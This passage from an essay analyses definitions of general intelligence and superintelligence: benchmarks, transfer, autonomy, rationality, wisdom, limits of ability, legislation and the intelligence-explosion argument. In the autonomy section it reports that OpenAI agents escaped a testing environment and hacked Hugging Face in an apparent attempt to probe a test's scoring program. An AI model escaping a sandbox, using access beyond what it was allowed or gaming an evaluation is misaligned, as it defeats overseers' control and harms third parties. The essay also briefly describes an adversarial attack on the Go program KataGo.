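| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Yes, with reliability | Yes, under new conditions | Not among their core properties | Part of the original meaning |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, across most valuable work | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

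### Breadth and jaggedness

Both sides accept that language models attempt a very wide range of tasks. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, noted that the models solve complex mathematical problems but struggle with "some very dumb problems", according to R&D World. Examples of these failures go out of date quickly.

Astra's results are still uneven. It scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on a test of writing software exploits, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of office work. These scores alone don't show that it is weaker at office work than at mathematics, because most people would score close to zero on the mathematics. Comparing it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tests is more informative. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than Sol on tests of customer service, scientific programming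 in Python, and reasoning about long documents. It also fell in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

An overall score can hide or exaggerate this pattern. On Artificial Analysis's combined index, Astra first scored 61, the same as Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Willison, 2026). On the version introduced on 7 September, Astra and Fable 5.1 shared the lead at 53.

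Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. Chen and colleagues could agree with him and still call Astra general, because they require a general system to do almost all human tasks, not every one. They would then disagree with Walsh about how many failures to allow, but whether Astra can handle customer service is a question of fact.

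### Transfer

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's best evidence of transfer is that models can translate between two languages even when the training data contains no translations between them. To do this, a model must combine what it learned about each language separately.

Experiments that change the training data give more direct evidence. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) compared fairly small models trained with and without computer code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent and general knowledge by up to 4.2 per cent. Programming performance rose twelvefold, so most of the benefit was in programming itself.

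In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not improved correspondingly in other fields. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone, in different ways. The model often lost abilities in other fields when it learned to imitate worked solutions, but its improvement carried over to them when it learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers.

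Transfer therefore happens, but how much depends on the training method. Both studies used models much weaker than Astra, and outsiders can't repeat them on the leading systems without the training data. This part of the disagreement is mostly factual. If Quattrociocchi and colleagues saw reliable transfer to unfamiliar conditions, their main objection would be much weaker.

### Autonomy

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures autonomy by a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, the horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above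 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it is unclear from the latest figure whether the best models could manage a week's work or a month's.

A model with a long horizon can still fail at short tasks. If a model had the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work and completed half of all 12-hour tasks, it should complete 80 per cent of tasks that last a little under 4 hours. In the measurement that Huxiu cited, the horizon at 80 per cent was only 70 minutes. One likely reason is that some kinds of task are much harder for the model than their length suggests, so jaggedness limits autonomy as well.

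Working unsupervised is different from choosing one's own goals. Chen and colleagues accept that current agents typically act only after a user gives them a task, but deny that this matters. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought they dismissed the point too quickly. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in response to new situations.

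Recent events make the facts less clear than either of them suggests. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked. They had evidently adopted an intermediate goal that nobody gave them, though it served a test that people had set. This case is weak evidence of general intelligence if general intelligence requires independent final goals. OpenAI's charter requires only highly autonomous work, so completing longer tasks more reliably would help systems meet its standard even without such goals.

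### Open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness in terms of an observer who studies a system's results and tries to predict the next ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting result number T after studying the first t results. A system is open-ended for that observer if its results are both novel and learnable:

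- Novel: for any later result T, there is an even later result T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). An observer who stops studying will eventually find the results harder to predict.
- Learnable: L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. Studying more of the earlier results makes a given later one easier to predict.

A ticking clock soon stops being novel. Television static is unpredictable, but watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict what comes next. A successful science is both novel and learnable, because later discoveries would surprise someone who had stopped following the field and make more sense to someone who had kept up.

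High scores on FrontierMath don't demonstrate open-endedness, since people wrote the problems and know the answers. OpenAI's research claims are more relevant. Brockman, the company's president, said in 2026 that a physicist gave one of its models a problem the physicist had worked on for some time and received a solution 12 hours later, but an anecdote from the company's president is weak evidence. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. The AGI Society points out that Astra only helped to formalise and verify the proof, which a more capable internal model produced. The proof had not yet been independently checked when the society wrote.

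If the proof is correct, it is strong evidence that an AI system can reach Chen and colleagues' third tier, at least in mathematics. It doesn't show that Astra can. It is also a single result rather than an open-ended sequence, and it answers a question that mathematicians had already chosen. A system that posed fruitful questions of its own and built on the answers would come closer to the definition.

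The critics have a better case when they object that current systems don't continue to learn from experience, because nearly everyone does this, while most people never make an important discovery. A language model can usually keep what it learns on the job only in notes or other stored records. Chen and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, and good notes might be enough for the task, so they need not count this limitation against it. Researchers could measure the gap by giving a model and a person the same unfamiliar job for several months and comparing how much each improves.

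## How intelligence differs from knowledge, rationality and wisdom

A language model that invents a historical fact may lack knowledge, or it may lack the judgment to answer "I don't know". People debating whether current systems are general often count both as failures of intelligence. The two are easier to tell apart under a narrower working definition of intelligence as the ability to solve new problems when one tries. Knowledge, rationality and wisdom can then each vary independently of intelligence and of one another.

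| Property | Meaning | Two people who differ mainly in this | Two machines that differ mainly in this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Working out new problems when one tries | Two beginners learn the rules of a card game, and one finds a winning strategy sooner | Two models learn from the same text, and one solves puzzles that the other can't |
| Knowledge | Having information stored | Two equally quick sisters, one of whom studied law | Two copies of a model, one of which has a law library |
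| Rationality | Believing what the evidence supports and choosing effective means to one's ends | Two equally able and well-informed investors, one of whom keeps failing shares to avoid admitting a mistake | Two programs make the same sales forecasts, but one ignores them and repeats last month's order |
| Wisdom | Judging well when no method gives a right answer, and recognising one's limits | Two equally skilled cardiologists, one of whom consults a junior colleague who knows the patient better | Two copies of a diagnostic program, one of which passes unfamiliar cases to a doctor |

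Intelligence, knowledge, rationality and wisdom are distinct by definition, but only evidence can show how strongly they are correlated in people. The best evidence is about rationality.

### Accurate belief and effective choice

In cognitive science, rationality has two parts, as Stanovich and West (2014) explain in *What intelligence tests miss*. Epistemic rationality means holding beliefs that fit the available evidence. Instrumental rationality means acting effectively, given one's goals and beliefs. A smoker who wants a long life and knows the risks has accurate beliefs but chooses badly. A driver who takes a sensible detour because she wrongly believes a bridge is closed chooses well, given her belief. That belief may even be rational, if a normally reliable map showed the closure.

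A machine can have accurate beliefs without being able to act on them, or choose well by its beliefs when they are wrong. A weather program can forecast accurately without choosing anything. AIXI can be set up with a reference machine that makes it expect zero reward forever if it departs from a particular policy. It then picks the best action according to its beliefs, but because it never departs from the policy, it can't discover whether that expectation is false.

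Stanovich and West trace reasoning errors to two main causes. One is not stopping to think. If a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, many people answer that the ball costs 10p. But then the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20. The right answer is 5p. The arithmetic is easy, yet large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong.

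The other cause is missing knowledge. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a virus, and that a test always detects it but also comes out positive for 5 per cent of people without it. Among 1,000 people, one has the virus and about 50 others test positive, so the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive result has the virus is about 1 in 51, or 2 per cent. When asked for this probability, people most often say 95 per cent. Someone who has never learned to take account of how rare a condition is may make this mistake even after thinking hard.

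### How far intelligence predicts rationality

Intelligence tests don't include problems that test rationality, and people who do well on them don't always reason more rationally. Over seven studies, *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) found that many of the best-known biases are uncorrelated with cognitive ability. They include framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes people's preferences, and the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a bad project because they have already spent money on it.

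Myside bias is the tendency to favour one's own side. In one experiment, people read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78 per cent thought that the United States should ban it. Others read the same about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51 per cent thought that Germany should ban it. People above the median in intelligence were just as biased as those below it.

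Ability did help with some other biases. Stanovich and West found that more intelligent people are less prone to belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. A typical test asks people to assume that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, then to say whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. It does follow. The instructions warn people to set aside what they know, and more intelligent people are better at doing so. Nobody warned the people who read about the cars, and each saw only one version, so they had no inconsistency to notice. Intelligence seems to help people correct a bias mainly when something alerts them to it.

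In 2016 Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which has 20 subtests. Stanovich described how some of these subtests correlate with intelligence in an interview with Hale (2016), in *Rationality Quotient*.

| What the subtest measures | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about probability, reasoning about science, financial literacy | About 0.50 or higher |
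| Avoiding overconfidence | 0.38 |
| Avoiding myside bias | 0.38 |
| Rejecting conspiracy theories | 0.34 |
| Resisting framing effects | 0.28 |
| Calculating expected value | 0.21 |
| Waiting for a larger sum of money | 0.06 |

The correlation of 0.38 for myside bias is well above what the earlier experiments suggested. Those experiments mostly used university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's, and this may have hidden part of the connection. Even so, a correlation of this size accounts for only about 14 per cent of the differences in bias.

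### The case that rationality tests mostly measure intelligence

The total CART score, however, correlates at 0.695 with a short set of tests of vocabulary and analogies, as Ritchie (2017) pointed out in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*. The two therefore share about 48 per cent of their variance, and he expects a fuller intelligence test would share more. He also complains that the book claims to measure something new without checking whether CART scores predict anything that IQ doesn't. Stanovich had told Hale that better prediction was not the aim, and that rational thinking is worth measuring in its own right.

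The low correlations for single subtests and the high one for the total are compatible. Suppose that 20 equally weighted subtests each correlate at 0.35 with intelligence and at 0.2 with one another. Their total will correlate with intelligence at

20 × 0.35 / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.2) ≈ 0.71

because what is peculiar to each subtest largely cancels out, while what they all share with intelligence adds up. So Ritchie is right that intelligence predicts overall rationality fairly well, and Stanovich is right that it predicts particular biases badly. If someone wants to know whether a clever judge will weigh evidence against her own side fairly, the correlation for that bias matters more than the one for the total.

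Other tests have given mixed results. *General Mental Ability and Decision-Making Competence* found that scores on the Adult Decision-Making Competence assessment were "largely indistinguishable from g". But a 2007 study by Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that decision-making competence predicted bad outcomes in people's lives even after accounting for fluid ability. Fluid ability is only part of g, so both findings could be correct.

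Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 adults ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality. With measurement error removed, the general factors for the two correlated at 0.54, and a model that treated them as the same thing fitted the data much worse. The researchers had to leave out one rationality test because people who did better on everything else did worse on it. The other three still had something in common after general intelligence was taken into account, but this was mostly skill with probability, so part of the difference between rationality and intelligence may reflect how much people have learned about probability.

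It is also unclear whether rationality is a single trait. Neuroscience News' *Independent of IQ, “Decision Acuity” Predicts Broad Range of Decision-Making Abilities* describes a study of adolescents and young adults that found one common factor, distinct from IQ. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* reports that several other studies found more than one factor. It adds that nearly all such studies used unreliable scores for some tasks and covered only a few of the known biases.

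### Knowledge and reasoning in language models

A system can answer a question because it has stored the answer or because it can work it out. The bat-and-ball problem no longer distinguishes the two in a language model, whose training data probably contained the puzzle and its solution many times. But an experimenter can alter the problem. If a kettle and a cup cost £2.30 together and the kettle costs £2 more than the cup, a model that has learned the method will answer that the cup costs 15p. An experimenter can learn more by keeping the familiar wording but stating that the bat costs £1, not £1 more than the ball. The ball then costs 10p, and a model that repeats the famous solution will answer 5p. Leaving out information needed for the answer, as in the medical studies that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, also tests whether a model was using that information.

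Separate tests of knowledge and reasoning can also show the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a high score for general knowledge but zero for on-the-spot reasoning, which suggests that even extensive knowledge is not enough for reasoning. Cognizant's tiny model is nearly the opposite case, because it solved many ARC puzzles with almost no knowledge of the world.

The boundary is not sharp, because methods of reasoning can themselves be learned. A person who solves the virus problem by remembering how to use base rates uses both knowledge and reasoning. Even a test of reasoning that excludes stored answers can't exclude everything a system has learned about how to find answers.

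### Wisdom as judgment about one's own methods

The psychologist Igor Grossmann describes wisdom as a way of reasoning about important social problems. It combines intellectual humility (knowing the limits of one's knowledge), seeking out other people's viewpoints, considering several viewpoints together, and recognising that circumstances are uncertain and may change.

He also co-wrote *Imagining and building wise machines* with Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), which proposes building wisdom into AI. They argue that people need wisdom for problems that analysis alone can't solve. For example, two values may have no common scale, a decision may change what the person making it cares about, or nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. Rationality tests measure something different, since their questions have correct answers. Wisdom and rationality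 overlap in one place, because overconfidence is a failure of both.

On their account, people handle such problems with rules of thumb and stories about what causes what. Wisdom also requires metacognition to check whether one has the information a rule needs, to choose between conflicting rules, and to notice when a rule gives an absurd or harmful result. The cardiologist in the table is their example of conflicting rules. She could follow "trust your judgment" or "trust knowledgeable experts", but she can't use either rule to decide between them. In another example, a mother advises her quarrelling children to put their relationship before money, but she would reconsider if one child were exploiting the other.

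Johnson and colleagues think AI systems are especially weak at this kind of metacognition. In Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom*, Johnson compares current AI to "a child genius". The group suggests giving models detailed dilemmas and having human raters judge the reasoning as well as the answer, since an answer may please a judge for the wrong reasons. Developers could also train a model to recognise when a situation calls for humility and act accordingly, perhaps by pausing to seek outside verification when its confidence is too low. The group reports no experiment showing that these proposals would make a model wiser in general.

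### Whether models know when they don't know

Johnson and colleagues cite mostly 2024 evidence that models don't know their own limits, and models have improved since. How much better they have become at admitting ignorance depends on how we measure it. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions.

| | Cautious model | Well-informed model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 90 |
| "I don't know" | 30 | 0 |
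| False answers | 10 | 10 |
| False answers as a share of all questions | 10% | 10% |
| False answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 100% |

The models look equally reliable when false answers are measured as a share of all questions, but the last row shows that the well-informed one never admits ignorance. GPT-6 Astra has a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it more useful. If the rate is calculated over all questions, the drop could come entirely from greater knowledge. A drop in the rate among only the questions a model fails to answer correctly would show that it had become more willing to admit ignorance.

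Admitting ignorance of a fact is only a small part of what Grossmann means by humility. Weak evidence is harder to recognise than a missing fact, so a model could learn to say "I don't know" about an obscure date and still rate news sources too confidently, as models did in Quattrociocchi and colleagues' comparison.

### Whether wisdom includes good ends

Psychologists disagree about whether a person with bad aims can be wise. In Robert Sternberg's balance theory, a wise person uses knowledge for the common good, guided by positive ethical values. Grossmann's earlier model includes only ways of reasoning, but a later model he developed with other researchers makes moral grounding part of wisdom. A fraudster might know his limits, see things from his victims' point of view and plan for everything that might go wrong. He would be reasoning wisely according to Grossmann's earlier model, but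 he wouldn't be wise according to Sternberg.

Johnson and colleagues mostly side with the view that wisdom is good judgment about means. One of their examples of wisdom is a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost and asks why, and they don't say whether the candidate deserves to win. Their reasons are practical, since people disagree about values and a machine built to serve today's values might hold back moral progress. They would prefer to give AI wise strategies, such as not acting when an action would be harmful by one of several conflicting standards. But even this strategy relies on the value judgment that avoiding harm is more important than whatever good the action might do.

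Johnson and colleagues also point out that people who reason wisely tend to care more about the common good, and hope that wise machines would too. This is weak evidence about machines, because most people already have some sympathy for others, and taking another person's point of view may work by arousing it. A machine without sympathy could use the same skill to manipulate people. They list malicious use of wise AI as an open question. If the definition of wisdom includes good aims, a wise machine would have them, but testers would have to establish a machine's aims before they could call it wise.

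### What each definition of intelligence includes

The definitions of intelligence in use among psychologists and AI researchers draw these boundaries in different places.

| Measure | Effective choice | Stored knowledge | Knowing one's limits | Good ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence tests | Not tested | Included, as in vocabulary | Not tested | No |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Included | Counts if it raises reward | Counts if it raises reward | No |
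| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Counts as part of skill | Lowers the score if relevant | Counts if it helps learning | No |
| The well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not tested separately | Included | Partly, as avoiding invented facts | No |

Legg and Hutter's measure makes instrumental rationality part of intelligence. It adds up the reward an agent actually collects, so an agent that works out the best action but doesn't take it gets no credit for its reasoning. A smoker who knows the risks would score lower on intelligence, whereas a psychologist would say she is intelligent but behaves irrationally.

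Chollet's measure of intelligence differs most in how it treats knowledge, because a stored solution lowers a system's score instead of raising it. In Chollet's view, a retired doctor who answers a medical question from memory shows knowledge, but would show intelligence only by learning something new.

Neither measure depends on whether an agent's ends are good. Legg and Hutter take the reward as given, so an agent would score as much for running a fraud as for running a hospital if the two environments had the same weight and gave the same reward. Chollet gives each task a value, but it reflects how much the skill matters to whoever makes the comparison, not what the system later uses the skill for. Leaving ends out of the definition of intelligence doesn't by itself establish the orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any level of intelligence can in fact be combined with almost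 any final goal.

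## Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

Neither Legg and Hutter's measure nor Chollet's stops at the human level, so both leave room for an intelligence far above any person's. The idea is older than either measure. In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1966), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He pointed out that designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better machines. This argument is the origin of the idea of an intelligence explosion.

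In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term as any intellect that does far better than humans in nearly every domain of interest. Most people now use this definition. It allows a few exceptions, whereas Good's machine has to outperform every human at everything and would not qualify if one comedian were still funnier.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A machine that worked like a capable office worker but a thousand times as fast would do about four years' work in an eight-hour day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing person or group across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, roughly as people are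 cleverer than other animals. A chimpanzee could not follow a geometry proof however long it had, and some ideas may be out of our reach in the same way.

Speed superintelligence is the easiest of the three kinds to understand, because speed has an obvious unit. A fast mind would still have to wait for cells to grow or a court to sit, so a thousandfold increase in speed would not shorten every project a thousandfold. The standard for collective superintelligence depends on the date chosen for comparison. Bostrom remarks that humanity today might come close to qualifying when compared with humanity in the Pleistocene. Critics mostly doubt the idea of quality superintelligence.

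### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician, but neither is simply more or less intelligent than we are. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2018 that people who fear superintelligence imagine intelligence as a magic potion that can solve any problem if there is enough of it. He thinks of it as a collection of mechanisms, each needing knowledge of its own subject. In 2021, Melanie Mitchell similarly called it a fallacy to treat narrow and general intelligence as parts of one continuum.

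The general factor in human test scores does not supply the missing scale, because it only ranks people against one another. But superintelligence doesn't need a single scale if one system is better than people at every ability that matters. If only three abilities mattered and the best humans scored 10 on each, a system that scored 11 on all three would be better than any human, however the abilities were weighted.

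| | Reasoning | Planning | Dealing with people | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best humans | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| System A | 100 | 100 | 5 | 68.3 |
| System B | 20 | 12 | 11 | 14.3 |

System A is far ahead of the humans on two abilities and behind on the third, so its rank depends on the weights. It falls below the humans if dealing with people gets more than about 95 per cent of the weight, which might be right for choosing a hostage negotiator. System B scores higher than the humans on every ability, a relation economists call dominance. Its weighted average is therefore higher whatever the weights, as long as none is negative: the humans' average is always 10, and B's is at least 11. B also wins if each system is judged by its weakest ability, or under any other rule that never penalises an improvement.

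Kelly's argument shows that some minds, such as those of a person and a squirrel, or systems A and B, can't be ranked without weighting their abilities, but it doesn't rule out a mind that ranks above ours. Current AI systems look more like A than B, which is a good reason to deny that they are superintelligent, but not to think that superintelligence is impossible.

### What the dominance argument leaves open

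Someone still has to list the abilities, and whether B dominates can depend on the list. Suppose "dealing with people" is divided into bargaining and comforting the bereaved. The best humans score 10 on each, while B scores 14 on bargaining and 8 on comforting. B's average is still 11, but it no longer dominates. The more finely the abilities are divided, the more likely it is that a person will be ahead on at least one. Bostrom allows for this by requiring superiority in nearly every domain, but then somebody must decide which exceptions are minor. Deciding that requires some of the weighting that dominance was supposed to avoid.

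The "best humans" in the table are also a composite, because no single person is the world's best at reasoning, planning and dealing with people. A system could outperform every individual overall and still do worse than a well-run university. Good compares his machine only with individuals, while Bostrom's collective form must outperform organisations too.

Dominance also provides no unit for measuring "far". B is ahead by only one point in dealing with people, and whether one point is a lot depends on the test. If the testers squared every score, the humans would have 100 on each ability and B would have 400, 144 and 121. The order would be the same, but the gaps would look much larger.

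Some units have a practical meaning. One could measure how many times longer people would take to do the same work, how large a team would match the system, or how often the system would win a contest. If fifty engineers need a month for what a system does in a day, most people would call the system far ahead at engineering. These units don't apply when no team could do the task at all, which is the case Bostrom's third form describes. Superintelligence is therefore a coherent idea once someone specifies the abilities and the units, though reasonable people could specify them differently and disagree about borderline systems.

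### Where more ability stops helping

A mind that is better than ours at everything could still be unable to do some things. Some tasks have a best possible score. For example, an ordinary adult can learn never to lose at noughts and crosses, so no superintelligence could beat her.

Chess has much more room above the human level. In the Elo rating system, a player who is *d* points ahead of an opponent should on average score

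1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs are rated at around 3,600 on lists of their own. People and top programs rarely play each other, so the two lists are only roughly comparable. If they were on the same scale, a lead of 700 points would mean that the program scored about 98 points in 100 games.

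The programs have much less room to improve. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, though nobody has proved it. Suppose a perfect player meets a program that makes a losing mistake in one game out of ten and draws the rest. The perfect player would score 55 points in 100 games, a lead of only 35 Elo points. Organisers of matches between top programs already start games from deliberately unbalanced positions, because too many would otherwise end in draws.

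Even in chess, the ceiling on useful skill depends on the opponent. Versions of the chess program Leela have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. A perfect opponent would win from that position, so Leela had to find moves that people answer badly. An agent that deals with fallible people can keep benefiting from skill that would be useless against a perfect opponent.

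Weather forecasting has a different kind of limit. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting those errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics by up to five days. They put the ultimate limit at about two weeks. Errors in the smallest features, such as individual gusts, grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added four days and each later one added half as much as the last, the total gain would never exceed eight days.

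Greater skill still helps within that limit. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on past weather, beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90 per cent of the measures its developers tested. It started with no better measurements, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. A superintelligence might improve on GraphCast and design better instruments, but somebody would have to build and install them. It would probably be no better than we are at predicting whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

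Sometimes the data no longer exist. If the only copy of a diary has burned, no amount of reasoning can recover every sentence, though a good historian might infer some of what was in it. And nobody can predict a fair coin more than half the time.

Other problems need too much calculation. Suppose the work of finding a salesman's shortest route doubles with each town added. A computer a million times as fast could then handle only about 20 more towns. But this is the worst case. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that none was shorter. They could do this because real problems often have structure that a clever method can exploit, which is also why the no-free-lunch theorems are less discouraging than they look.

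An agent can also get around a limit by choosing another route to its goal. For example, finding a 128-bit encryption key by trial and error would take about five trillion years on average at a billion billion guesses a second, but a thief who is good at deception might persuade someone to hand over the key.

A small advantage can have large effects when it is repeated. A trader who is right 51 per cent of the time has only a slight edge on a single bet at even odds, but over 10,000 such independent bets she has about a 98 per cent chance of coming out ahead.

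Pinker is right that intelligence cannot solve every problem, but that doesn't show that the best humans are near the limit of what it can solve. Before strong chess programs existed, nobody could have measured how far grandmasters were from the limit. The same is true today of running a company or designing a drug.

### Measuring ability above the human level

Most tests compare a system's answers with answers that people wrote. This method fails when the system is right and those people are wrong. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the official answers to three of them are wrong. A system that gets every question right scores 97, while one that has memorised the official answers scores 100. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, which is close to the range where a few such errors could decide which of two systems ranks higher.

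One way around this problem is to use tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that they are 83 and 97 by multiplying. Similarly, mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a simple program check every step. This matters for OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which Astra helped to formalise. If the program accepts the proof, people can rely on it even if they could not have found it, but they must still confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the problem. Few subjects have anything like a proof checker, and even a checked proof can show only that a system has done something no person had managed, not how far its abilities exceed people's.

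Contests can rank systems without any human answers. If system A scores ten points for every one that B scores against it, and B does the same against C, Elo ratings put A 800 points above C even if no human could beat C. But a highly rated system can still have a serious weakness. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any professional. Amateurs could beat their program, but it beat KataGo by luring it into a particular kind of blunder. People learned to do the same without a computer's help, so KataGo's superhuman rating did not mean that it dominated people in every situation that arises in Go.

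Measures that use human performance as the unit have a different problem, which is that they can only measure ability up to a limit. Astra's score of close to 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 leaves its successors almost no room to improve, but they can still be compared by the number of actions they take, until they reach the shortest possible solution. METR could measure time horizons well beyond 16 hours by making longer tasks, but a task that no person could finish has no human completion time to measure.

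The remaining option is to judge a system by what happens in the world, such as whether patients recover or a business makes money. These outcomes don't depend on an examiner's knowledge, but they are slow to arrive and partly a matter of luck. Suppose one system forecasts 72 per cent of events correctly and another 70 per cent. If they forecast different events, each would need to make about 4,000 forecasts before the gap was twice its usual random variation. Even a profit at the AI-run shop in San Francisco would have been weak evidence of superhuman management, because it was only one result.

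### Superintelligence in law and politics

Politicians now use the term "superintelligence" without saying how to measure it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition, but it includes no test for whether a system qualifies. A law would need such a test, even if a short public appeal may not.

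Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these traits: it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, it can "match or exceed" human performance across most domains or tasks, and it could potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Since matching people is enough, the performance requirement is closer to what most writers call AGI. The bill gives no test for any of the traits. Developers' duties would depend on whether they used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a system, which is easier to check. The Department of Energy would evaluate those systems and advise Congress on whether superintelligence was likely.

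A vague definition matters more in the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, which would permanently ban superintelligence. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, though the bill has little chance in the present Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The definition in the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Anyone who accepts Chen and colleagues' case that current models have general intelligence could conclude that this wording would ban them. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower definition, under which a system must outperform people across most domains.

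Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its other abilities. A narrow system that could do this would count as superintelligent under the bill but not under Bostrom's definition. Defining the term by danger avoids having to measure intelligence on a single scale, but regulators would need a way to detect the dangerous capability without letting a system use it. The summary leaves questions like this to a new federal agency.

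The Trump administration has used the word without any comparison with people. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't specify a single testing method. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's commentary *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has, for now, the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing law, and that the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a separate definition. Until Congress adopts one, agencies can use "super intelligence" in their reports even for a program that recommends films.

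## What arguments about AI risk assume about intelligence

People who want to ban superintelligence fear that humans would lose control of it. They argue that AI will improve itself faster and faster, that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that intelligence brings power. Other arguments about AI risk don't depend on general intelligence. Since the arguments assume different things about intelligence, a criticism that refutes one may not affect the others.

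### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would certainly start an intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this idea into an argument with three premises:

- People will build AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI will soon lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
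- AI+ will soon lead to AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Soon" can mean decades, and Chalmers allows that a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest might stop the process. The last premise depends on Good's reasoning that a machine more intelligent than people could design better machines than people can. Since people designed this machine, it could design one better than itself, and its successor could do the same.

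This reasoning implies that each generation will be better than the last, but it doesn't establish by how much. The result depends on whether the improvements shrink from one generation to the next.

| Improvement in each generation | After 10 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% and so on | 2.59 times the start | No limit, and 1,000 times the start after 73 generations |
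| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 1.33 times | No limit, but more than 600 generations to double |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 1.21 times | Stops at about 1.21 times |

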